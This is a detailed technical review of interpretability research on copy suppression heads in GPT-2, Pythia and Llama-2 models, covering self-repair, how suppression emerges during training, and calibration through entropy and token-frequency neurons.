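McDougall and colleagues tested this idea by giving heads from several model families two scores. The anti-induction score measured how strongly a head's direct effect suppressed the correct next token in a repeated random sequence. The suppression score measured how strongly it suppressed the correct name in the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 had the highest score on both.

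Random tokens have no grammar and no subject, so a head that relied on the structure of the name task should not score highly on them. The correlation therefore suggests that one general rule produces the behaviour in both tasks. It also helps explain why these heads looked odd when researchers first found them. The correct answer in both tasks is always a token that has already appeared, so a head that suppresses copying seems to push the model towards the wrong answer. In ordinary text, copying is often wrong, so the same behaviour reduces the average loss.

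The correlation leaves out heads that lower the correct token in one task and raise it in the other. McDougall and colleagues later filled part of this gap with a comparison on OpenWebText. They selected positions where the logit lens's top-ranked token was already in the context, and measured how much each head lowered that token. No head lowered these tokens while raising the correct token in the random sequences, and none did the reverse.

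However, some heads suppressed in only one of the two settings. A head that acts only on repeated random sequences may instead be matching the prefix A, as the name "anti-copying prefix search" implies. Copy suppression is at best a partial explanation for those heads, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two triggers because both direct attention to B.

### Evidence from other models

McDougall and colleagues tested whether a predicted token draws a head's attention to earlier copies of itself in GPT-2 Medium, using the same weight calculation they had used on L10H7. The two heads with the clearest result were among the three that worked most strongly against the correct name in the name task. This is good evidence that the link between the attention pattern and the suppression isn't peculiar to one head, although GPT-2 Medium is from the same family as the model containing L10H7 and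 was trained in much the same way.

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters, but with weaker effects than in GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, the Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. So neither a shared matrix nor dropout is necessary for copy suppression. A shared matrix may strengthen it, though, because McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models, which all use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

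In the largest models tested, L26H28 (Llama-2 7B) and L30H24 (Llama-2 13B) stood out as copy suppression heads on OpenWebText, but they changed the logits much less than L10H7 does. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour over more of them. They tested heads individually, so they don't show whether total suppression also falls with model size.

On the name task, heads in Llama-2 had even smaller direct effects and no longer fell into groups that raised and lowered the prediction of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues conclude that larger models perform the task in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly to the correct name. Wang and colleagues had found that even in GPT-2 Medium, some heads with a strong direct effect did not attend to the two names. L10H7's behaviour on the name task is therefore a poor guide to how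 larger models handle names.

No one seems to have published a comparable test on the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. The two Llama-2 models that McDougall and colleagues tested are three years old, so it is uncertain how common or strong these heads are in current models.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found another effect of negative heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated all three name movers at once and expected the model to lose most of its ability to choose "Mary", but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because later heads changed their behavior.

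McDougall and colleagues define self-repair as later components partly compensating when an earlier one is removed or disturbed. They take the definition from *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, and cite that paper as a reason to also study self-repair in larger models with other architectures.

Copy suppression directly explains part of the repair. Normally, the name movers strengthen the prediction of "Mary", and the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 weaken it by a smaller amount. Without the name movers, the negative heads have a much weaker prediction to suppress, so most of their suppression disappears too, which partly offsets the lost boost.

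To measure how much each component contributes to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct effect on the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers. If x(c) is the effect of component c before the removal and y(c) its effect afterwards, its share of the repair is

(y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i)), where the sum runs over all components after the name movers.

Suppose a negative head contributes −1.5 to the logit difference before the removal and −0.3 afterwards. This change raises the logit difference by 1.2, even though the head's contribution still counts against "Mary". If the changes in all later components add up to 3, this head accounts for 40 percent of the repair.

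In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39 percent of the self-repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression because the heads' preference for "Mary" depends on the name movers. Normally, both heads attend to "Mary" much more than to "John". When the researchers replaced only what the two heads received from the name movers with values from a run with unrelated names, L10H7's attention to "Mary" exceeded its attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 on average, and L11H10's by 0.0006.

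These numbers may also explain why L10H7 went from working against the correct answer to slightly favouring it after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. The logit difference they measured is the logit of "Mary", the correct answer, minus the logit of "John", which appears twice in the sentence. A suppressing head that attends about equally to every mention of a name would lower "John" more than "Mary", which would increase the difference. L10H7 could therefore have raised the logit difference while still suppressing whatever it attended to.

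### Backup heads

Most of the remaining repair comes from other parts of the model, including heads that respond to the name movers in the opposite way. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name mover heads, which become important only when the ordinary name movers are missing. Four of them behave much like name movers even in the intact model. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. The count of eight depends on a threshold that Wang and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily.

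When the name movers promote "Mary", backup heads attend less to "Mary", while negative heads attend more. When the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit, while negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less. Both changes increase the lead of "Mary", but only the backup heads replace some of the missing copying.

McDougall and colleagues found this difference in the model's weights. They took the 141 names in GPT-2's vocabulary that consist of a single token and calculated what a name mover writes when it attends to each one. They then used that output as the query of a later head and compared it with the keys for all 141 names. The calculation corresponds to the matrix

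MLP0(W_E)ᵀ · W_OVᵀ · W_QK · MLP0(W_E).

W_OV belongs to the name mover and W_QK to the later head, while MLP0(W_E) again gives each token's vector after the first MLP. The name that the name mover has copied should rank near 1 if the later head attends to it and near 141 if the head avoids it. The median rank was 1 for L10H7 and L11H10, and between 136 and 141 for three of the backup heads, L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2.

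Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the compensation, since a model that loses random parts during training has to learn to work without them. That may be true of backup heads, but the part of self-repair that comes from copy suppression doesn't need dropout to explain it. Any head that suppresses a copied prediction will suppress less once the copying stops, and copy suppression exists in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

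The two negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 acts one layer earlier, so when it lowers a token, L11H10 has less of a prediction left to suppress. If L10H7 is missing, L11H10 suppresses the token more. McDougall and colleagues measured this on OpenWebText. When they removed L10H7's influence through later components but left its connection to L11H10 intact, the loss rose by 0.0008, half as much as when they removed that connection too. Half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss therefore comes from changing how much L11H10 suppresses.

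Self-repair makes ablation experiments harder to interpret. If Wang and colleagues had looked only at the model's output, they would have concluded from the 5 percent drop that the name movers hardly matter. Negative heads cause a related problem. Methods that search for the components behind a correct answer may ignore any head that works against that answer, and so give an incomplete account of how the model produces it.

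### Prediction or past exposure

The name task helps show whether copy suppression is triggered by how often a word has occurred or by what the model is about to predict. In the example sentence, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that responded only to the number of occurrences would suppress "John" more. L10H7 and L11H10 suppress "Mary" instead, which suggests that they respond to the model's upcoming prediction.

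The experiment on the name movers' output is even stronger evidence, because the negative heads lost their preference for "Mary" even though the text, and so the number of times each name occurred, stayed the same. Past exposure alone therefore can't explain what they suppress. Exposure is still necessary, since a head can only attend to tokens in the context, but which of those tokens it suppresses depends on what earlier heads have written.

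McDougall and colleagues also strengthened the prediction by adding scaled copies of the output of L9H9, a name mover, to the residual stream from which the negative heads form their queries. The more they added, the more the negative heads attended to "Mary". The same happened when they added only the component of the output along the unembedding vector for "Mary", so a stronger prediction is enough to increase the heads' attention.

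McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between L10H7's attention scores for "Mary" and for the first "John" by its sources in the residual stream. The two name movers in layer 9 contributed most, as expected. But for both of them, the part of the output perpendicular to the unembedding vector for "Mary" contributed slightly more than the part along it. L10H7 therefore also responds to something in the name movers' output that the logit lens does not show as a prediction of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly depend on the unembedding direction, since removing the signal along it changed their effects very little.

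This weakens the claim that the trigger is a prediction in the strict sense of a raised logit. But the perpendicular part also comes from the copying heads, so this doesn't support the idea that the negative heads respond only to exposure. The safest description is that L10H7 responds to signs that earlier heads are copying a word, including a raised logit for that word.

In some models, a suppressing head works without receiving a copying head's output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers, trained to sort lists, in which one head copies tokens and another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head must be responding to the same input that triggers the copying, not to the copying head's output. It changes that output only slightly.

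## How suppression develops during training

Training produces heads that copy and a later head that undoes some of their copying, which is odd because the copying heads could simply have stayed weaker. To find out how this happens, researchers examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training.

### Three theories of origin

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what L10H7 does, but they also offer three theories of why it forms. They call these theories speculative and suggest how training checkpoints could test each one.

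One theory is that negative heads curb overconfidence. Once a model gives a token a probability close to 1, raising that token's logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is correct but increases it a lot if the token is wrong. At 99 percent, for example, the loss is 0.01 nats if the token is correct and at least 4.6 nats if it is wrong.

Another possible explanation is that negative heads curb naive copying. Because words tend to recur, early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and negative heads would then form to correct the excess, as with the second "love" in the proverb.

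The last theory applies to models like GPT-2 that use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token. If nothing else were added, the unembedding would take the dot product of that vector with itself, so the token's own logit would be the vector's squared length. The model would therefore tend to predict that every token repeats immediately, such as "and" after "and". A negative head could cancel this tendency.

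| Theory | What checkpoints should show |
|---|---|
| Curbing overconfidence | As the head forms, it helps most where a wrong token has a probability near 1 |
| Curbing naive copying | The head forms at about the same time as other heads begin to copy |
| Cancelling self-copying | Early in training, tokens usually attend to themselves in this head |

The overconfidence and naive copying theories overlap more than the table suggests. Let p be the probability that a model gives a token in some kind of context, and q the frequency with which that token actually comes next there. The average slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit is

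p − q.

Slightly lowering a token's logit reduces the average loss only if p, the probability the model gives the token, is greater than q, how often the token is correct. Even a high probability may not be too high. If a model gives a token 99 percent and is right 99 percent of the time, the small effects of changing the logit when the token is correct balance the large effects when it is wrong, and a head that lowered the logit would increase the average loss. Both theories require p to exceed q. Under the overconfidence theory, this happens at probabilities close to 1, while under the naive copying theory it happens for words copied from the context, however probable they are.

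McDougall and colleagues warn that an attention head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. L10H7 may have started suppressing related words, such as "prison" after "prisons", only after the head had formed.

### A period of preferring the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin tracked performance on the name task during the training of the 160M, 410M and 1B Pythia models, which each have 154 public checkpoints. They counted how often a model gave the correct name ("Mary") a higher logit than the repeated one ("John"). Random guessing would score 50 percent.

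All three models started out preferring the correct name in about 50 percent of sentences. This share fell well below 50 percent within the first 2,000 training steps and later rose almost to 100 percent. Pythia 160M reached its lowest point, which Dahiya and Blondin call the floor, at step 2,000, with 31.7 percent. Meanwhile, it kept improving at predicting ordinary text. Its loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

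The dip also appeared in nine further runs of the 160M model with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights. Their lowest points ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 percent and averaged 27.7 percent. The dip also occurs without rigid sentence patterns. On 34 sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand with varied syntax, Pythia 160M preferred the correct name only 2.9 percent of the time.

At the floor of the dip, however, the model does not usually answer "John". It gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 percent and the correct name 1.2 percent, and its top prediction is neither name in almost 99 percent of sentences. The dip reflects a weak tendency to predict words from the context, which is stronger for the name that occurs twice. The match between the two mentions doesn't seem to give "John" an extra boost. Dahiya and Blondin found that the two mentions together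 raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads in Pythia 160M that made the correct name less likely at the floor, and found 21 out of 144. They then replaced these heads' outputs at the end of the sentence with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference in favour of the correct name by 0.80 on names and sentence patterns not used to select the heads. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

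To test whether these heads raised the logit of "John" by reading the name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads took from the first "John" with what the heads would have taken from another name in that position. In Pythia 160M, the logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and that of the substitute rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name they read.

Dahiya and Blondin also compared the 21 heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output. Replacing the 21 heads raised the logit difference by 1.09 on this test's sentences, while none of the 200 sets raised it by more than 0.06. In a second 160M model, chosen for its more frequent checkpoints, the best comparison set had almost as large an effect as the selected heads. The evidence for a distinct group of copying heads is therefore strong in the released model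 but weaker in the second.

### The suppressing head arrives later

Dahiya and Blondin traced the suppressing heads of the finished models, such as L8H9 in Pythia 160M, back through training. At the floor, L8H9 gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the second "John" and lowered that name's logit by only 0.03. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, the head gave the second "John" 85 percent of its attention and lowered the logit by 1.34. By the end of training, it lowered the logit by 6.22.

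To test whether the head's absence helps explain the dip, they copied its mature weights into the floor checkpoint and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Step at the floor | Accuracy at the floor | Head's attention to the second mention at the floor | Accuracy with the mature head | Share of the eventual improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | 0.9% | 68.7% | 35.3% |
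| Pythia 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | 6.2% | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | 1.4% | 81.0% | 40.5% |

The last column compares logit differences. In Pythia 160M, the transplant raised the difference from −0.753 to 0.849. The rest of training raised it to 3.790, so the transplant recovered 1.602 of the total improvement of 4.543.

One head can therefore reverse the preference, although it doesn't account for the whole recovery. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 10.7 percent. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 left Pythia 160M at 36.3 percent accuracy, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of the old one. The mature head worked with the early model's activations, so the early model must already have contained much of the information the head needs.

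Removing the suppressing head from the fully trained models lowered their accuracy to between 78 and 99 percent, so other components support the correct answer too. In the 410M model, also transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share from 67.9 to 88.1 percent.

The same order appears in two of Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, both gave the repeated name the higher logit, and removing the head that would later suppress it changed the logit difference by about 0.002. In the finished models, removing that head lowered the difference by 1.93 and 1.51. Accuracy also dipped on a factual task in which the prompt states the capitals of two countries and the model must then give the first one again. It fell to 8.3 percent at step 3,000 and recovered to 91.7 percent. The head that lowers the competing answer in the finished model had almost no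 effect during the dip.

Suppression develops after copying, roughly as the naive copying theory predicts, but with some delay. In the second 160M model, the copying heads were measurably harmful by step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

The overconfidence theory fits less well. If suppression forms to correct near-certain predictions, the repeated name should have had a high probability before the suppressing head appeared, but its probability was 2.4 percent. This evidence is indirect because the head formed during training on ordinary text, where other repeated words may have had much higher probabilities. The broader form of the theory could still be true, since 2.4 percent is too high for a name that is almost never correct in that position.

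### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin offer two tentative explanations for why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated word a likely prediction, or the training data may determine the order.

They also trained very small transformers on an artificial task that shows how data could do this. In most sequences, the three symbols were all different and the correct answer was the last one, so x, y, z gave z. In the remaining 2 to 10 percent, the third symbol repeated the first and the correct answer was the middle one, so a, b, a gave b. In all ten runs, accuracy on the rare sequences fell below chance at some point in training.

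A model that cannot yet distinguish the two cases does best by following the common rule everywhere, even though it then gets every exception wrong. It can learn the exception only after it can detect the repeated symbol. In language, copying may likewise develop before suppression because "this word will probably recur" is a simple rule that usually helps, while its exceptions depend on more of the context.

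In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin mixed sentences from the name task into ordinary text. When these sentences made up 5 or 15 percent of the training sequences, accuracy on new names dipped below chance and then recovered. At 30 percent there was no dip, and without any such sentences the model never learned the task's rule. The dip therefore depends on how rare the exceptions are, as expected if the model learns the common rule first. Neither experiment traced the attention heads involved, so although such data can produce the dip, the mechanism may differ from the one in Pythia.

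### Whether the Pythia head suppresses copying

L8H9 lowers "John", the wrong answer, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers "Mary", the right one. L8H9 could still be performing copy suppression, because the three steps that define it (prior copying, attention and suppression) apply to both right and wrong answers.

L8H9 clearly lowers the logit for "John". In the fully trained model, it also attends almost exclusively to the second of the two earlier mentions of the name. If the head only matched the predicted word against the words in the context, it should divide its attention more evenly, since both mentions are the same token. L8H9 may therefore rely on a signal that the name has occurred before, which only the second mention can carry.

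One of Dahiya and Blondin's experiments is consistent with this. They replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a sentence with no repeated name, and L8H9's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. But the replacement removed both the repetition and the name "John" from that position, so the experiment can't show which of the two the head responds to.

It is also unclear whether earlier layers trigger L8H9 by predicting "John". Of the 21 copying heads at the floor, 12 are in earlier layers and could influence L8H9. The other nine are in the same layer or later ones, so their output cannot affect it. A direct test would remove the copying of "John" from the earlier layers of the finished model and check whether L8H9 then attends less to the name, as L10H7 attends less to "Mary" without the name movers.

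On current evidence, L8H9 meets the third step of the definition, meets the second only in part, and may not meet the first. Its development during training is good evidence that suppression of a repeated word can develop after copying, but heads like L10H7 may develop differently.

### Training without credit for copying

Checkpoints show the order in which heads develop, but not how they would have developed under a different training objective. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, which they call HAPAX after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have copied correctly.

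The rule concerns pairs of neighbouring tokens. If x(j) is the token at position j, the loss at j does not count when some earlier position i in the same window satisfies

x(i−1) = x(j−1) and x(i) = x(j).

If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, for example, HAPAX training leaves "Dursley" out of the loss when it follows a later "Mrs", but keeps it as context. Such exclusions covered 31.7 percent of the training tokens. On random sequences that repeat after 25 tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's.

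Şahin and colleagues then examined the ten heads in the HAPAX model with the strongest prefix matching, the attention pattern that induction heads and anti-induction heads share. They mean-ablated the heads one at a time. For six of the ten, this raised the probability of the token to be copied, so those heads had been lowering it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, gives the corresponding figure for the ordinary model as two in ten.

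Removing the reward for copying might be expected to leave the model indifferent to repetition. The masking rule suggests why it produced suppression instead, although this explanation is an inference from the rule and not a result that Şahin and colleagues report. Suppose that token A occurred earlier and B followed it. When A occurs again, there are two possibilities:

- B follows again. The pair A B is then a repeat, and the loss does not count.
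- Some other token follows. The loss counts, and B is wrong.

So whenever the loss counts after a repeated A, the correct next token is by construction neither B nor any other token that has followed A in the window. In the earlier notation, q is zero for all of these tokens, so the slope p − q is positive whenever the model gives them any probability. Training therefore always pushes their logits down, which is what an anti-induction head does to B.

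Two other results fit this explanation. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text rose at first, as the model got better at language in general, and then declined. Its loss also ended up higher on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, the reverse of the usual pattern. A model that only ignored repetition should still have benefited from the longer context. Repeats are more common later in a text, so a model that avoids predicting them would do worse there.

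The ablations do not show exactly how the six heads reduce the token's probability. A head can do this by lowering the token's logit directly or by raising the logits of other tokens. When Şahin and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, the token to be copied was seldom among those that the suppressing heads promoted most, which is compatible with either mechanism. They also selected the heads for matching the prefix A, so the result doesn't show whether an earlier prediction of B would trigger them, as it would trigger a copy suppression head.

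Such heads may attend to the earlier continuation, even though training never rewards copying it, partly because the attention pattern forms easily. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The second model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though its later heads were untrained. Previous-token heads are probably useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from fragments. If they also cause some later heads to attend to B, training mainly has to determine whether those heads make B more or less likely.

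### What the experiments leave open

The HAPAX result favours a broad version of the naive copying theory, in which heads learn to suppress repeated words where the model would otherwise predict them too often. The model does not need to be confident in B for suppression to develop, since any probability for B is too much under this rule. Nor does suppression require a shared embedding matrix, because the model follows the Pythia design, which uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. But the result also suggests that suppression can form without strong induction heads already in place, which does not follow from the naive copying theory.

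HAPAX is an extreme case, though, because it leaves out the 31.7 percent of tokens on which copying succeeds. Ordinary training includes these tokens, so q is often well above zero and a head that always suppressed B would do harm. The experiment shows that the reward can determine whether a head copies or suppresses, but it doesn't show how much suppression ordinary text should produce.

Neither experiment explains why an ordinary model has both copying heads and copy suppression heads instead of just weaker copying heads. One possible reason is the softmax in attention. A copy suppression head attends more to a word when the copied prediction is stronger, and the softmax can make this attention grow faster than the prediction. The head could then leave weak predictions almost untouched and cut strong ones sharply, while weaker copying heads would reduce all of them in proportion. In that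 case, the overconfidence theory would also help explain why suppression persists, even if naive copying starts it.

Dahiya and Blondin propose changing how copying develops during training and measuring what happens to suppression, an experiment that could separate the causes. If naive copying is the cause, delaying it should delay suppression too.

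## Suppression as calibration

McDougall and colleagues write in their abstract that L10H7 improves the model's overall calibration by suppressing naive copying. A stronger view is that suppression heads exist to correct the model's confidence. This view combines three claims: the head improves calibration, it formed during training for that reason, and it does nothing else. Evidence for one claim need not support the others.

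### Measuring confidence

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, under which a model is calibrated if a fraction of about p of its predictions with probability p are correct. For example, about 30 percent of the tokens that the model assigns a probability of 30 percent should come next. A common summary measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. According to a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), modern neural networks still have significant gaps, usually because they are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply.

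A model can be well calibrated and still predict poorly. For example, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text would be calibrated, but its loss would be high.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The entropy H is zero if one token has all the probability, and 10.8 nats if GPT-2 gives all 50,257 tokens the same probability. H doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it can't show on its own whether the model's confidence is justified. But if the model's probabilities were right, its average loss would equal its average entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a calibration error as the difference between the actual average loss and the average entropy. A model is overconfident if its average entropy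 is lower than its average loss.

McDougall and colleagues measure overconfidence differently. They plot how often predictions are correct against the probability the model gave them, and subtract the line for a perfectly calibrated model. They then compare the result with the same curve for a model that is always certain. The score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain.

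### How much suppression is best

Suppose that a model gives a token probability p in some kind of context, and that the token actually comes next there with frequency f (the q of the previous section). Lowering the token's logit by d multiplies its term in the softmax by e^(−d). The sum of all the terms then shrinks by a factor of

1 − p + p·e^(−d).

The logarithm of this factor is negative, and it is the change in loss whenever some other token comes next. If the suppressed token itself comes next, the loss also rises by d. The expected change in loss is therefore

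f·d + ln(1 − p + p·e^(−d)).

As in the previous section, the slope is the gap between frequency and probability, here f minus the token's new probability. The loss therefore falls until the new probability equals f and then rises, so the best d is

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(f / (1 − f)).

For p = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the best d is ln 4, or about 1.39, which calibrates the model's prediction of one token in one kind of context. The loss rises by 0.92 nats in the 20 percent of cases where the token does come next and falls by 0.47 nats in the rest, for an average fall of 0.19 nats. Stronger suppression shrinks this gain, which reaches zero at a d of about 3.3. Beyond that, the model would do better with no suppression.

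A head has no access to f, because f is measured over many texts. It can respond only to what the residual stream contains, such as which word earlier layers are copying and how strongly. Training can make d depend on these signals. If the signals are the same in several contexts, the head must apply the same d to all of them, and the best d makes the token's average new probability equal to its average frequency across those contexts.

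Even an ideally trained head can therefore raise the loss in a whole class of contexts. Suppose two kinds of context are equally common and both have p = 0.5, but the token comes next 40 percent of the time in one kind and never in the other. A head that can't distinguish them should again use d = ln 4. The loss then falls by 0.47 nats in the contexts where the token never comes next, but rises by 0.08 nats in the other kind.

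The formula also implies that, for a given f, suppression should increase with p. When McDougall and colleagues strengthened the copied prediction of "Mary", L10H7 attended more to that name, which roughly fits this pattern but doesn't show that the head suppresses by the right amount.

### L10H7's effect on confidence

McDougall and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to entropy by comparing the entropy of the model's final prediction with the entropy after subtracting the head's output. Most heads in GPT-2 Small lower entropy, as one might expect, because predicting well means concentrating probability on a few likely tokens. But L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, raise it less.

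Suppression doesn't always raise entropy. A small reduction in a token's logit does so only if −ln p for that token is smaller than the entropy H, which is true of the model's leading predictions but not of unlikely tokens. In the made-up example with "love" at 71 percent and "war" at 26 percent, subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.83 nats. Subtracting 4 lowers it to 0.52, because "war" now has most of the probability. The rise in entropy therefore suggests that L10H7 mostly weakens strong predictions without eliminating them.

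The same three heads stand out on the overconfidence measure. L10H7 reduces overconfidence the most, while most other heads increase it.

McDougall and colleagues write in the preprint that removing L10H7's direct effect takes the model from overconfident on balance to underconfident. But the caption of their figure states that the head decreases overconfidence, and removing such a head should make the model more overconfident. The published version repeats both statements.

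The caption is probably correct, because it agrees with the entropy result and with the head's tendency to suppress likely tokens. The sentence may have the direction reversed, with the head's presence taking the model from overconfident to underconfident. In that case L10H7 overcorrects, and the model might be no better calibrated with the head than without it.

### Neurons that work like a temperature setting

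Engineers can make a finished model less confident without changing its top prediction. They divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

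Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons do almost the same thing. A neuron is one unit of an MLP. The MLP multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by its activation, a number that depends on the context, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2's final layer whose output vectors were unusually long but barely affected the logits, and named them entropy neurons. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they had no use.

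Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the unembedding. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output increases the stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

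In an idealised case, suppose that the part of the stream that affects the logits has length a, and that the neuron adds a vector of length b in the ignored directions. The effective temperature is then

T = √(1 + b²/a²).

If b equals a, T is about 1.41. In the earlier example, that temperature would lower "love" from 71 to 62 percent and raise "war" from 26 to 31 percent. The loss on "war" would fall, but "love" would remain the top prediction at any temperature. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" alone would instead raise "war" to 67 percent.

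Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring the effect on the loss, once with LayerNorm free to adjust its divisor and once with the divisor held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, it removed much of the effect. LayerNorm accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma models.

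The strongest entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11). In one web text, the model confidently and wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and this neuron activates and reduces the loss. Over many tokens, it does what they call hedging, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very high losses when the model is confidently wrong.

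Researchers have also discovered token-frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. An unsure model tends to predict tokens roughly according to their overall frequencies, so moving the prediction towards or away from those frequencies changes the model's confidence.

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies and makes it less confident. It does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. By contrast, function words such as "of" and "the" are among the tokens that L10H7 suppresses least.

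### Confidence on repeated text

Induction heads make a model very confident when a passage repeats, which makes repeated text a good test of confidence control. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages of web text, each twice in a row. Loss and entropy fell sharply on the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

Capping neuron 11.2378 at its average activation on the first copy lowered the entropy on the second copy by up to another 70 percent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming much more confident. On natural texts with a repeated six-token phrase, the same intervention lowered the entropy by up to 20 percent.

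Neuron 11.2870 is strongly active only during the first few tokens of a repeat, when the evidence that the repetition will continue is weakest. For example, if a text contains "Mr. Smith" and later another "Mr.", the next word may be a different name.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for what activates these neurons. When they effectively switched off the induction head L5H1 by making it attend only to the first token, the activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, it fell only to about 8. This average contains no information about the particular token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that copying is under way. L10H7, by contrast, depends on which token earlier heads are copying, since it has to attend to that token.

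The evidence for a general signal is preliminary. Inserting the induction heads' average output on the first copy, before anything had repeated, barely raised the entropy neuron's activation. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that later components combine the induction heads' signal with one from duplicate-token heads, and that the entropy neurons depend on both.

Token-frequency neurons have the opposite effect on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues held down the activations of three of them in Pythia 410M, entropy rose on the second copy, so these neurons had been making the model more confident. One of the three, neuron 23.417, makes the model less confident on ordinary text. Its effect may differ on repeated text because it promotes rare tokens, which would strengthen the copied token whenever it is rarer than its competitors.

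### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor, they should have no effect in a model where the divisor is constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with constant divisors. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss.

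The model also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, which is below its loss on all three text collections that Baroni and colleagues used (2.64 to 2.76 nats). Its expected calibration error rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. The paper prints the original value as 0.0019, but that lies outside the confidence interval it gives, 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of entropy neurons alone cannot explain such a large rise in overconfidence.

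Their results also affect how precisely anyone can measure L10H7. Baroni and colleagues list McDougall and colleagues among the many researchers who treat the divisor as constant when estimating what a head adds to the logits. Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, this shortcut produced an average error about half the average size of the true direct effect on the correct token's logit. The error for L10H7 could be larger or smaller.

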